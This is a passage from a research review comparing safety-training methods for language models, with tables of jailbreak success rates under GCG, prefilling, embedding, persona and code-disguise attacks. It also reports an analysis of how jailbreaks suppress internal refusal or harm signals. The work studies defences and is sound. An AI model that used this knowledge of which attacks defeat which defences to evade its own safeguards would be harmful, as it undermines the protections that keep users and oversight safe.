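SFT's main drawback was a lower MT-Bench score, which fell by about one point on Llama-3 and 1.7 on Mistral. SFT trains a model to imitate every answer in the safe set, including the ordinary conversations. The hidden-state methods use that text only to check that the model hasn't changed. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from copying weaker answers, and better training text might prevent that loss.

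DPO made Llama-3 refuse too much and Mistral too little. On Llama-3 it nearly eliminated harmful replies to WildGuardTest but cut compliance with the harmless WildJailbreak prompts from 92.0% to 28.4%. On Mistral it preserved almost all harmless replies, but the model still answered a quarter of HarmBench requests. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the starting model. The Llama-3 result may also reflect the training data, since every DPO pair taught the model to prefer a refusal. These results are therefore weak evidence of how DPO would perform if some pairs taught the model to answer harmless prompts.

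The XSTest column is harder to interpret. Its percentages fit a set of 450 prompts, the size of the full benchmark with 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, so the column may not measure over-refusal alone. Another problem is that Zou and colleagues' retain set contains XSTest prompts, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained circuit breakers without them. Yousefpour and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap matters. The released Llama-3 model complied with 85.78% of XSTest prompts but only 52.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while their retrained version complied with 84.44% and 89.2%.

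### A text loss against the full set of attacks

NPO is the only loss of its kind here that Yousefpour and colleagues ran through all eight benchmarks. It amounts to DPO with the preferred response removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The NPO loss falls as the harmful answer $y^{-}$ becomes less probable than it was under the frozen copy. Unlike SFT on refusals, NPO trains on the harmful answers. This is close to Zou and colleagues' idea of covering outputs instead of inputs, but NPO acts on the probability of the text rather than on hidden states.

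The next table gives ASRs in percent. The prompt column is the average over the four out-of-distribution benchmarks that use only prompts: HarmBench, DAN, TrustLLM and PAP.

| Model and training | Unseen prompts | GCG | Prefilling | Input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, original** | 13.8 | 36.9 | 85.0 | 79.6 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.4 | 51.7 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 1.7 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 41.7 |
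| RepBend | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| **Mistral-7B, original** | 44.9 | 68.1 | 95.0 | 89.6 |
| NPO | 0.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 22.1 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 13.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| RepBend | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

On Llama-3, the paper reports an average success rate for prompt-based attacks of 1.08% against NPO and 3.00% against RepBend. Without WildGuardTest, which is in-distribution, the gap shrinks to less than a percentage point. NPO also refused more than half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so its small remaining lead could be due to a general tendency to refuse.

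The order reverses when the attacker has more access. Across the GCG, prefilling and input-embedding attacks, Llama-3 averaged 26.5% with NPO and 3.3% with RepBend. More than two thirds of that gap comes from the input-embedding attack, which optimizes the vectors a model receives in place of words and so requires a copy of the model.

Whether a loss acts on text or on hidden states does not predict how the methods rank. On Mistral, NPO, a text-based loss, had a lower ASR than circuit breakers on unseen prompts, GCG and input embeddings, and a higher one only on prefilling. On most of these tests, RepBend also beat circuit breakers, another hidden-state method, by more than it beat NPO.

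The retrained circuit breakers may be an unfairly weak baseline. Over the three attacks that need more access, attack success against them averaged 28.1% on Mistral and 18.0% on Llama-3. For the models that Zou and colleagues released, the averages in the same tests were 12.2% and 10.2%. Different data and settings therefore changed the result substantially, even with the same type of loss.

RepBend held one embedding attack to an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.3%, but it was less effective against SCAV, a stronger attack that uses the model's internal representation of harm. When applied through embeddings, SCAV reached an ASR of 39.1% on the RepBend version of Llama-3 and 23.8% on the RepBend version of Mistral, compared with 58.4% and 59.7% on the original models.

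### Whether text losses leave the internals alone

Yousefpour and colleagues attribute NPO's weakness to its targeting only the model's outputs, not its internals. They support this with the logit lens, a technique that translates the hidden state at each layer into the next word it would predict. When they forced the RepBend model to begin a harmful answer, its later layers predicted random words with low confidence, while the original Llama-3 continued the text. This shows that RepBend changed the internals, but the comparison did not include NPO, so it does not show whether NPO left them unchanged.

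A better test in the same paper edits the model's weights to suppress refusal, using Arditi and colleagues' refusal-direction method. After this edit, the original Llama-3 complied with 80.3% of HarmBench requests, the NPO model with 76.9%, the released circuit-breaker model with 33.8% and the RepBend model with 5.9%. NPO had reduced harmful replies almost to zero on ordinary prompts, but the edit undid nearly all of that reduction. This suggests that NPO mainly strengthened the model's existing refusal mechanism, while the hidden-state methods also damaged its ability to write the harmful answer.

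Even so, text losses can change a model's internals a lot. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that users fine-tune on harmful data. Their defence, SafeHold, adds two output losses to every training step. One keeps the first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts close to the original model's, and the other is SFT on a complete refusal of each prompt. Across five models, fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised the average ASR on malicious-code benchmarks from 52.0% to 95.1%. With SafeHold, the average ASR after fine-tuning was 23.1%.

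Tian and colleagues then looked for neurons whose activity helped distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They found 1,498 to 4,524 in each original model. Harmful fine-tuning without SafeHold reduced the activity of 44% to 55% of them. With SafeHold, 63% to 77% of those suppressed neurons were more active than in the undefended model, although neither of its losses has a hidden-state term.

Those percentages make the neuron result look stronger than it is. Tian and colleagues selected neurons that had become less active in one training run, and some of these would probably be more active in any other run. They also counted even the smallest rise as a rebound. Their measurement of the harmfulness direction avoids the selection problem. Undefended fine-tuning turned that direction an average of 54.4° from its original position, and SafeHold reduced this to 20.4°.

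These results, like the earlier findings of Jain and colleagues on SFT and DPO, show that text losses change a model's internals. They don't show that a model trained with a text loss would withstand an embedding attack. SafeHold preserves a model's existing refusals during other training that would make it more compliant. Tian and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts, but not against attacks on embeddings or weights.

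The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, in which a text loss changes hidden states only as much as needed to change the probabilities of the training text. An attacker with access to the model can then push it into states that no ordinary text produces, where that training may have little effect. But a hidden-state loss can fail there too, as the retrained circuit breakers did on 42% and 56% of embedding attacks. RepBend may have resisted the same attack because it moves harmful states much further, or because of its cosine term. The paper's ablations don't test either explanation against the embedding attack.

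### Other matched comparisons

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) compared the same losses on four other models. The goal was to stop models from answering harmful requests put in the past tense, which they often do. The training data included such requests, so the experiment tests how efficiently each loss fixes an attack seen in training and is weaker evidence about transfer. Each entry below gives the ASR on past-tense requests, then the share of harmless prompts refused on the hard part of OR-Bench, both in percent.

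| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 / 28.9 | 51 / 12.9 | 38 / 70.5 | 28 / 43.5 |
| SFT, 5% refusals | 21 / 50.8 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 89.0 | 21 / 57.9 |
| SFT, 30% refusals | 3 / 80.3 | 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 94.9 | 8 / 91.8 |
| DPO | 38 / 33.2 | 49 / 15.0 | 37 / 66.8 | 25 / 48.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 / 84.8 | 47 / 13.1 | 36 / 71.1 | 20 / 43.1 |
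| RepBend | 11 / 77.9 | 30 / 12.2 | 27 / 84.7 | 23 / 42.8 |

Every large reduction in attack success came with heavy over-refusal, whichever loss was used. On Llama-3.1, circuit breakers stopped the attack completely but refused 84.8% of the harmless prompts, and SFT with 30% refusals gave similar results. Circuit breakers had little effect on Qwen and Gemma, and DPO had little effect on any of the four models.

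The hidden-state losses did have one advantage, in over-refusal. RepBend cut Qwen's ASR from 51% to 30% without increasing over-refusal, and circuit breakers cut OLMo's from 28% to 20%. Whenever SFT reduced ASR, over-refusal rose by at least 14 percentage points. Hidden-state training may therefore cause less over-refusal than SFT when the reduction in ASR is moderate, even if it doesn't when the reduction is large.

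Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, matched the training examples more closely, but compared DPO with activation steering, which alters a model's hidden states as it runs but doesn't change its weights. Their results are averages over three models. On AIM, a role-play jailbreak, DPO reduced the ASR from 41.1% to 2.7%. The best steering method reduced it only to 30.8%, and two simpler ones barely changed it. DPO and the best steering method increased refusals of harmless prompts by similar amounts, from 20.5% to 27.7% and 28.1% respectively.

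This is evidence against the idea that intervening on hidden states is enough for broad protection, but it is weaker evidence against circuit breakers or RepBend, which retrain the weights on many examples. Guan and colleagues also found that further training on harmless instructions raised the DPO-trained model's ASR on AIM to 43.6%, slightly above the original model's ASR before the same training.

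Other groups have had less success than Yousefpour and colleagues in keeping RepBend models helpful. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained RepBend alongside circuit breakers and measured 9.2 percentage points more over-refusal on Llama-3 and 9.9 on Mistral. With RepBend, Llama-3 garbled only 0.1% of its answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts, but Mistral garbled 10%. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method labelled RB, apparently RepBend, cut Llama-3's ASR to 5.46%, but the model refused 75.96% of harmless prompts. The 89.2% compliance in the original comparison is real, but it depends heavily on the model, the data and the tuning.

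## Whether jailbreak prompts change the model's internal reading of harm

Refusal trained on hidden states can transfer to a jailbreak, a prompt reworked to defeat refusal, only if the disguised request still produces the representation that was trained. Researchers have given two accounts of how jailbreaks work. In the lowered-harm account, the jailbreak makes the model represent the request as harmless, so the states that would lead to a refusal never appear. In the suppressed-refusal account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the jailbreak prevents that representation from leading to a refusal.

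### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The main support for the suppressed-refusal account is Zhao and colleagues' *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, which studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. When the researchers removed the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

One test examined the models' mistakes on instructions without jailbreaks. It compared the hidden states for these mistakes with two clusters, one from harmful instructions that a model refused and one from harmless instructions that it accepted. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful cluster. At the last token of the whole prompt, the same requests were closer to the harmless cluster. Harmless requests that the model had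 wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Of the positions tested, only the last instruction token had hidden states that grouped prompts by harm in all three models.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the clustering results, the model might represent the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. They therefore intervened on the hidden states, using a harmfulness direction computed at the last instruction token and a refusal direction computed at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the two directions could not be distinguished by refusals alone.

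After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

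This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction differs from a refusal direction, because it pushed the models towards an affirmative word. The test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. "No" is the right answer to the cake question, but a refusal direction might also make that kind of word more likely. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request produced "No" as well. A reader raised a related objection on the forum LessWrong, where Zhao and colleagues had posted their work. The researchers replied that the direction acts shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens whose meaning depends on the context.

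The researchers then measured which clusters jailbreak prompts fell into. The refusal signal dropped for all of the jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed strong for some. A classifier based on the harm clusters flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, flagged 17.8%. The harm signal was therefore still readable in most of these prompts.

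Harmful fine-tuning seems to act on refusal in much the same way. When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harm signal hardly changed. Tian and colleagues measured a large rotation in the harmfulness direction, but the two results are compatible because the line between two clusters can rotate while the clusters stay well apart.

### A component that jailbreaks share

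*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, EACL 2026) provides the broadest support for the lowered-harm account. The study tried 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B were easy to jailbreak. The three Llama models resisted most attacks, so the later steps used only the two or three types that worked on them.

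For each type of jailbreak $j$, they computed a jailbreak vector from 282 pairs of prompts:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h(\text{jailbroken }x)-h(x)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last instruction token in a middle layer, so $v_j$ is the average shift the jailbreak causes. They subtracted this vector from the hidden states at every token while the model processed prompts that had previously jailbroken it, including prompts of other jailbreak types. If each type worked through a separate mechanism, subtracting the vector from one type should have little effect on the others.

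They also built a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the original words. They removed this direction from each jailbreak vector, leaving a residual vector, to test how much of the effect came from harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Residual vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
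|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT-7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

A vector derived from one jailbreak counteracted nearly all the others, even when it came from the meaningless strings that GCG produces. Removing the harm component from the vectors eliminated much of this effect in six of the seven models. The residual vectors still worked better than random ones, so the jailbreaks also had something else in common. On MPT-7B, that other component accounted for almost all of the effect.

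Each Llama row uses only 37 to 50 prompts. The last two models have identical residual figures, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error. Subtracting a vector at every token also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 16 percentage points, so Qwen's near-perfect result probably overstates how precisely the vector targets jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's hidden state and the harmfulness direction. Effective jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most models, with the largest drops in Vicuna-13B and much smaller ones in MPT-7B. But larger drops didn't clearly correspond to higher success rates. Hiding the request among unrelated writing tasks, such as a sonnet and a haiku, caused one of the largest drops but worked only 32.7% of the time on Vicuna-13B. The role-play jailbreak AIM worked 96.6% of the time with a smaller average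 drop. On Qwen, another persona prompt succeeded on about 96% of requests while barely lowering the similarity.

If jailbreaks worked only by lowering the model's internal reading of harm, larger drops should produce more successes. Ball and colleagues suggest that in some cases the model registers the harm but does not refuse, or that its training to follow instructions takes precedence. Under either explanation, the suppressed-refusal account would still apply to at least some attacks.

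### How far to trust a reading at one token

Both groups took their main harm readings at the last token of the instruction. In a jailbreak, that token is often part of the wrapping, such as a closing rule or an optimized string, rather than the harmful request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of this token explained prompts' projections onto the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A jailbreak could therefore lower the reading partly by changing the final token.

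The token doesn't fully explain the harm projections, which still correlated at 0.74 on average across models trained with the same recipe after the paper corrected for it. Ball and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over every token of the instruction. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT-7B, but the conclusions were similar. Their finding that jailbreaks tend to lower the harm reading therefore looks sound, though the size of the effect is less certain.

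Jailbreaks may both lower the model's internal reading of harm and weaken the components that produce refusals. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven jailbreak strategies on five models. The jailbreaks shifted hidden states towards those of safe prompts. They also weakened components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote an affirmative answer. The shifts in hidden states and components were strongly correlated, but this doesn't show whether the lowered harm reading caused the loss of refusal.

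### Different attacks, different signals

Some of the disagreement disappears when the attacks are examined separately. Chua and colleagues measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B on successful jailbreaks of three types, and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | remains | suppressed |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | suppressed | remains |
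| Disguise as program code (CodeAttack) | suppressed | suppressed |

The suppressed-refusal account describes DAN well, and the lowered-harm account describes CodeAttack. PAIR fits neither account fully. Its prompts lowered the harm reading, which is consistent with the lowered-harm account, but they got harmful answers even though they activated the refusal direction. Evidently, a projection onto the refusal direction is not enough to predict what the model will do.

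### Moving jailbreak activations back

If jailbreaks work by shifting a model's hidden states, moving the states back should restore refusal. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the hidden states of jailbreak prompts differ from those of other prompts. They trained a classifier at each layer of four chat models to distinguish plain harmful requests, harmless requests and GCG jailbreaks. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate from the tenth or eleventh layer onwards. When the test also included two other kinds of jailbreak, accuracy stayed above 90% in most layers of three models, but mainly in the middle layers of the fourth, Vicuna-7B.

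Jailbreak prompts therefore seem to occupy a region separate from both harmful and harmless requests. However, the classifiers may have learned to detect the style of a jailbreak rather than anything about harm, because their harmless examples were ordinary instructions and included no harmless requests written as jailbreaks.

SafeInt leaves the model's weights alone and adds a small trained edit at layer 12, applied to the prompt's last token:

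$$\tilde h=h+U^\top(Wh+b-Uh)$$

The matrix $U$ picks out a small subspace of the hidden state. The edit replaces the state's coordinates in that subspace, $Uh$, with new ones, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest unchanged. Since the new coordinates depend on $h$, the edit can change the hidden state a lot for a jailbreak prompt and very little for a harmless one.

Wu and colleagues trained the edit with three losses on hidden states. A classification loss trains the edit so that classifiers at later layers label jailbreak states as unsafe. A contrastive loss pulls jailbreak states towards the states of ordinary harmful requests, and away from those of harmless requests and from their original values. A reconstruction loss penalizes changes to the states of ordinary harmful and harmless requests.

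The only jailbreaks in the training data came from GCG, but the edit also worked on other jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates for Vicuna-7B, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Each attack was tested on 50 requests, so one request changes the rate by two percentage points.

| Attack | Original | With SafeInt |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (in training) | 90 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 82 | 2 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 64 | 0 |
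| PAIR | 54 | 2 |
| TAP | 84 | 8 |

The model's MT-Bench score fell only from 5.21 to 5.09, though without the reconstruction loss it fell to 4.09. Wu and colleagues also optimized GCG and AutoDAN directly against the defended model. Neither attack succeeded on the same requests, and on another set the more successful one reached an attack success rate of 6%. They did not measure over-refusal or compare their defence with SFT, DPO or circuit breakers, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a text loss would have transferred as well.

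SafeInt supports the idea that displaced hidden states cause jailbreaks to succeed, but it doesn't show which signal was displaced. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal, not the harm signal, at the last token of a formatted chat prompt. Moving that token's hidden state towards that of a refused request might restore the harm reading, the refusal signal, or both.

### A harm signal in the answer

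Even if a model internally represents a prompt as harmless, it still has to write the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues tested whether that answer can be detected from the model's hidden states. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations without changing them, on the same data as their circuit breakers. The probes checked every token of the response, at layer 16 in Mistral and the final layer in Llama-3. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal.

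Zou and colleagues chose thresholds that gave roughly the same refusal rates as the circuit-breaker models on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. For Llama-3, the rate was 6.2% under every defence. The linear probe separates harmful from harmless states with a flat boundary, while the MLP, a small neural network, can use a curved one. The table gives ASRs in percent.

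| Attack | Original | Linear probe | MLP probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3:** none | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Human-written prompts | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Optimized input vectors | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| **Llama-3 average** | **32.6** | **9.0** | **6.8** | **3.1** |
| **Mistral average** | **80.6** | **19.0** | **14.3** | **11.2** |

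The probes don't change the model, so their success shows that the signal was already in its hidden states. On Llama-3, the MLP probe cut the average attack success rate by 79%, from 32.6% to 6.8%. The linear probe cut it by 72%, so a linear boundary captures most of the usable signal. Rerouting did better on average, but on Mistral the MLP probe beat it on human-written prompts and optimized input vectors.

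Hidden-state training can therefore still work when the prompt carries only a weak harm signal, provided the loss also covers the answer. Rerouting does cover the answer, which fits Zou and colleagues' earlier example of an obfuscated opening that triggered the circuit breaker only once Mistral began to write.

The comparison favors the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them or optimize against them. It also can't show that the model represented the request as harmful, so it doesn't settle which of the two accounts of the prompt is right. A probe trained on harmful answers may respond to what the model is writing, regardless of how the model represented the request. That is still enough to stop an answer.

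Chua and colleagues found the same kind of recovery with directions computed from the first 32 tokens of the response. Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts showed strong harm and refusal signals, close to those of other harmful answers. Answers to CodeAttack showed weaker signals, but these were still distinct from those of harmless answers. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so the results reflect the signal's peak strength rather than its strength throughout the response.

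### What each account predicts for hidden-state training

If a model still represents a jailbroken request as harmful, a loss that ties refusal to that representation should transfer to disguises absent from training. Training on refusal text might transfer less well, because it can strengthen refusal, which the jailbreak suppresses, without tying it more closely to harm. Tying refusal more closely to harm should also reduce over-refusal, since Zhao and colleagues found that models internally represent wrongly refused harmless requests as harmless.

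If the jailbreak weakens the harm signal, a loss on prompt states should transfer less well, unless the training data include similarly disguised prompts. Chua and colleagues propose including such prompts when computing the directions. A loss on answer states could still work, but only to the extent that the signal returns during the answer.

Chua and colleagues trained models with SFT and with their own method, HARC, on the same examples, so their results allow a partial test. HARC raises the harm and refusal projections together on harmful text, at both prompt and answer positions. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

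| Attack | Llama-3.1: original | SFT | HARC | Qwen-2.5: original | SFT | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |

HARC had no clear advantage over SFT on PAIR, which lowers the harm signal but leaves the refusal signal active. This result would be expected if strengthening refusal is enough when the refusal signal remains active. On CodeAttack, which suppresses both signals, SFT made the attack more successful and HARC helped only a little. HARC's clearest gains over SFT were on persuasion and nested fiction, but Chua and colleagues didn't report harm readings for those attacks. They also didn't report ASRs for DAN, the attack for which the suppressed-refusal account gives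 the clearest prediction.

Over-refusal changed as predicted. On Llama-3.1, SFT raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 10.9% to 23.9%, while HARC lowered it to 3.5%. The link between harm and refusal may not explain the whole difference, because HARC also has a term, which SFT lacked, that keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts close to their original values.

Training on the answer did not fully make up for a weak harm signal in the prompt. Circuit breakers cut Llama-3.1's attack success rate from 65.5% to 3.5% on persuasion prompts and from 47.0% to 11.7% on PAIR, but only from 35.0% to 27.7% on CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal recovered least during the answer under CodeAttack.

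## Harm categories left out of training

Leaving a category of harm out of training tests whether, for example, a model trained to refuse help with hacking also refuses help with harassment. This is a different test from a new jailbreak. Zou and colleagues' argument for circuit breakers doesn't settle whether refusal will transfer to a new kind of harm, because the harmful answer is also new.

### The six-category matrix

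In the most direct test, Zou and colleagues split the circuit-breaker training data into six categories of harm, used representation rerouting to train a separate model on each, and measured every model's ASR on all six. Of the 36 results, six are for the category the model was trained on, and the other 30 are for categories left out of its training. Each result is an average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, TAP-T, GCG, prefilling and altered hidden states.

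A held-out ASR means little alone, because the original model may already refuse most requests in that category. It helps to compare it with two other ASRs on the same test category, those of the original model and of the model trained on that category:

$$\text{transfer share}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{held-out}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{trained}}}$$

Suppose the original model complies with 40% of harassment requests, one trained to refuse harassment complies with 4%, and one trained to refuse cybercrime complies with 22%. The transfer share is (40 − 22)/(40 − 4) = 18/36, so training on cybercrime reduced compliance with harassment requests half as much as training on harassment did.

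Zou and colleagues published the grid as a figure with a written summary. On Llama-3, attack success rates were low when the training and test categories were the same, and otherwise depended largely on how close the two categories were. Training on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, transferred further than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. On Mistral, they called the training data "relatively robust to distribution shifts in categories of harm".

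Broad categories may have transferred better partly because they overlap with other categories. A collection of requests about illegal activity is likely to include some fraud and some hacking, and Zou and colleagues don't describe filtering out training examples that fit two categories. Broad categories may also have supplied more examples. The narrow categories, which transferred less, are therefore the cleaner test.

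The Mistral result is more favourable to hidden-state training. In the main experiment, the original Mistral had an average ASR of about 80% across these six conditions, compared with about 43% for Llama-3. Mistral had little refusal training, so a low ASR on a held-out category would have to come mostly from rerouting, unless the training had damaged the model more generally. Zou and colleagues did not rule out such damage, because they did not report how often the category-specific models failed on harmless requests.

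Prefilling and altered hidden states accounted for about two thirds of the original Llama-3's average, so the grid gives little evidence about ordinary typed requests on subjects left out of training.

### Training on refusals of one kind of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether text training on one harm category transfers to others. They first fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 on ordinary instructions alone. The resulting helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench requests. Starting from this model largely avoids the influence of a company's earlier refusal training.

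They then used SFT on 500 ordinary helpful exchanges and 500 harmful requests with safe answers. The harmful requests covered many categories for the broad models, but all concerned either harassment or illegal activity for the narrow models.

A larger language model wrote the safe answers by criticizing and revising the helpful-only model's replies over three rounds. It followed one of four "constitutions", or sets of written principles: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, and one for a subordinate assistant that defers to humans. For a training request about how to ruin a coworker's reputation, all four constitutions led to a refusal, but the training text gave different reasons for it. The reason was the loss of trust and cooperation in the consequentialist answer, and the coworker's dignity and rights in the deontological one.

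Del Pinal and colleagues chose two held-out categories that were far in meaning from the training data. They tested the harassment-trained models on chemical and biological harms, and the models trained on illegal activity on misinformation. They used two language models to screen 700 candidate training prompts for each pair. They found no illegal-activity prompts with misinformation and two harassment prompts with chemical or biological content, which they removed.

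The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions. Asterisks mark the two screened tests.

| Test category | Helpful-only | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6 | 10.1 | 39.3* | 9.0 |
| Cybercrime | 89.2 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Harassment | 85.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| General harm | 95.6 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
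| Illegal activity | 93.2 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Misinformation | 90.7 | 9.1 | 26.7 | 20.5* |

Training on harassment reduced harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects from 97.6% to 39.3%. Relative to the broad models, the transfer share is 67% for this pair and 86% for training on illegal activity and testing on misinformation. This is substantial transfer from text alone, but on both screened tests the narrow models still gave harmful answers at least twice as often as the broad ones.

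Refusal trained on illegal activity transferred further to chemical and biological harms and to cybercrime than refusal trained on harassment did, which resembles Zou and colleagues' finding about broad categories. Overlap is again a possible reason, because Del Pinal and colleagues did not screen the illegal-activity data for chemical or biological content, and one of their test prompts in that category is a request for places to buy party drugs.

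The reasons given in the training text also seem to matter. After harassment training, the rate of harmful answers to chemical and biological requests ranged from 31.9% for the consequentialist model to 44.3% for the virtue-ethical and subordinate models. After broad training, the consequentialist model had the highest rate of the four, at 13.8%. There were only 42 such requests, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

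Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the transfer occurs because a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and fine-tuning selects one of them. To support this, they asked the models whether they agreed with various ethical statements. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological ones, and the deontological model trained only on harassment agreed with 96%. But they did not train a version on refusals without reasons, so it isn't clear how much the ethical arguments contributed. They also did not report refusals of harmless requests, although the models' answers about ethics show that they did not refuse everything.

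### A full matrix for text training

*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) has a grid closer in form to Zou and colleagues'. For each of five harm categories, Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a chat model to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and another to begin them by complying. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model. They changed less than 5% of the weights, selecting them by estimating each component's effect on refusal.

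The loss covered only the opening phrases, so this is close to the shallowest form of text training. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-3-4B on requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Higher rates are safer, and bold marks tests on the trained category.

| Test category | Original | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9 | **92.8** | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
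| Hate | 65.0 | 92.5 | **83.8** | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Health | 10.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | **50.0** | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Legal | 30.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | **75.0** | 80.0 |
| Sexual | 70.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | **97.5** |

Training on the matching category gave no overall advantage. The bold cells (matching categories) average 79.8% and the others 81.4%, compared with 47.8% for the original model. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, averaging 92.4% on matching categories and 94.9% on the others, compared with 69.4% before training. In both models, the transfer share was slightly above 100%.

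The health row appears to rest on only ten prompts, so its differences are weak evidence. Several of the test sets also include neighbouring kinds of harm, so the categories overlap. Still, overlap alone can't easily explain the near-complete transfer, because training on crime raised refusals of sexual requests and training on sexual content raised refusals of legal requests.

Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to between 1.2% and 11.2%, depending on the training category, but its refusals of harmful prompts rose far more. The edited models evidently still distinguished most harmful requests from harmless ones, although a general increase in refusal could explain much of the pattern.

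Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the transfer to model components that the harm categories share. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the 20% of components that mattered most for each category, then measured the overlap between each pair of selections. The average Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number in either selection) was 0.571, which means the two selections had about 73% of their components in common. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.11.

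Some of this overlap may come from how they found the components. They compared refusal openings with compliant ones, using the same two lists of phrases for every category. The shared components may therefore handle the wording of a refusal more than the recognition of harm. That would be enough to improve refusal in a chat model that already recognizes harmful requests. It might do less for Del Pinal and colleagues' helpful-only model, which had not learned to refuse any harmful requests.

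### Shared and category-specific harm signals

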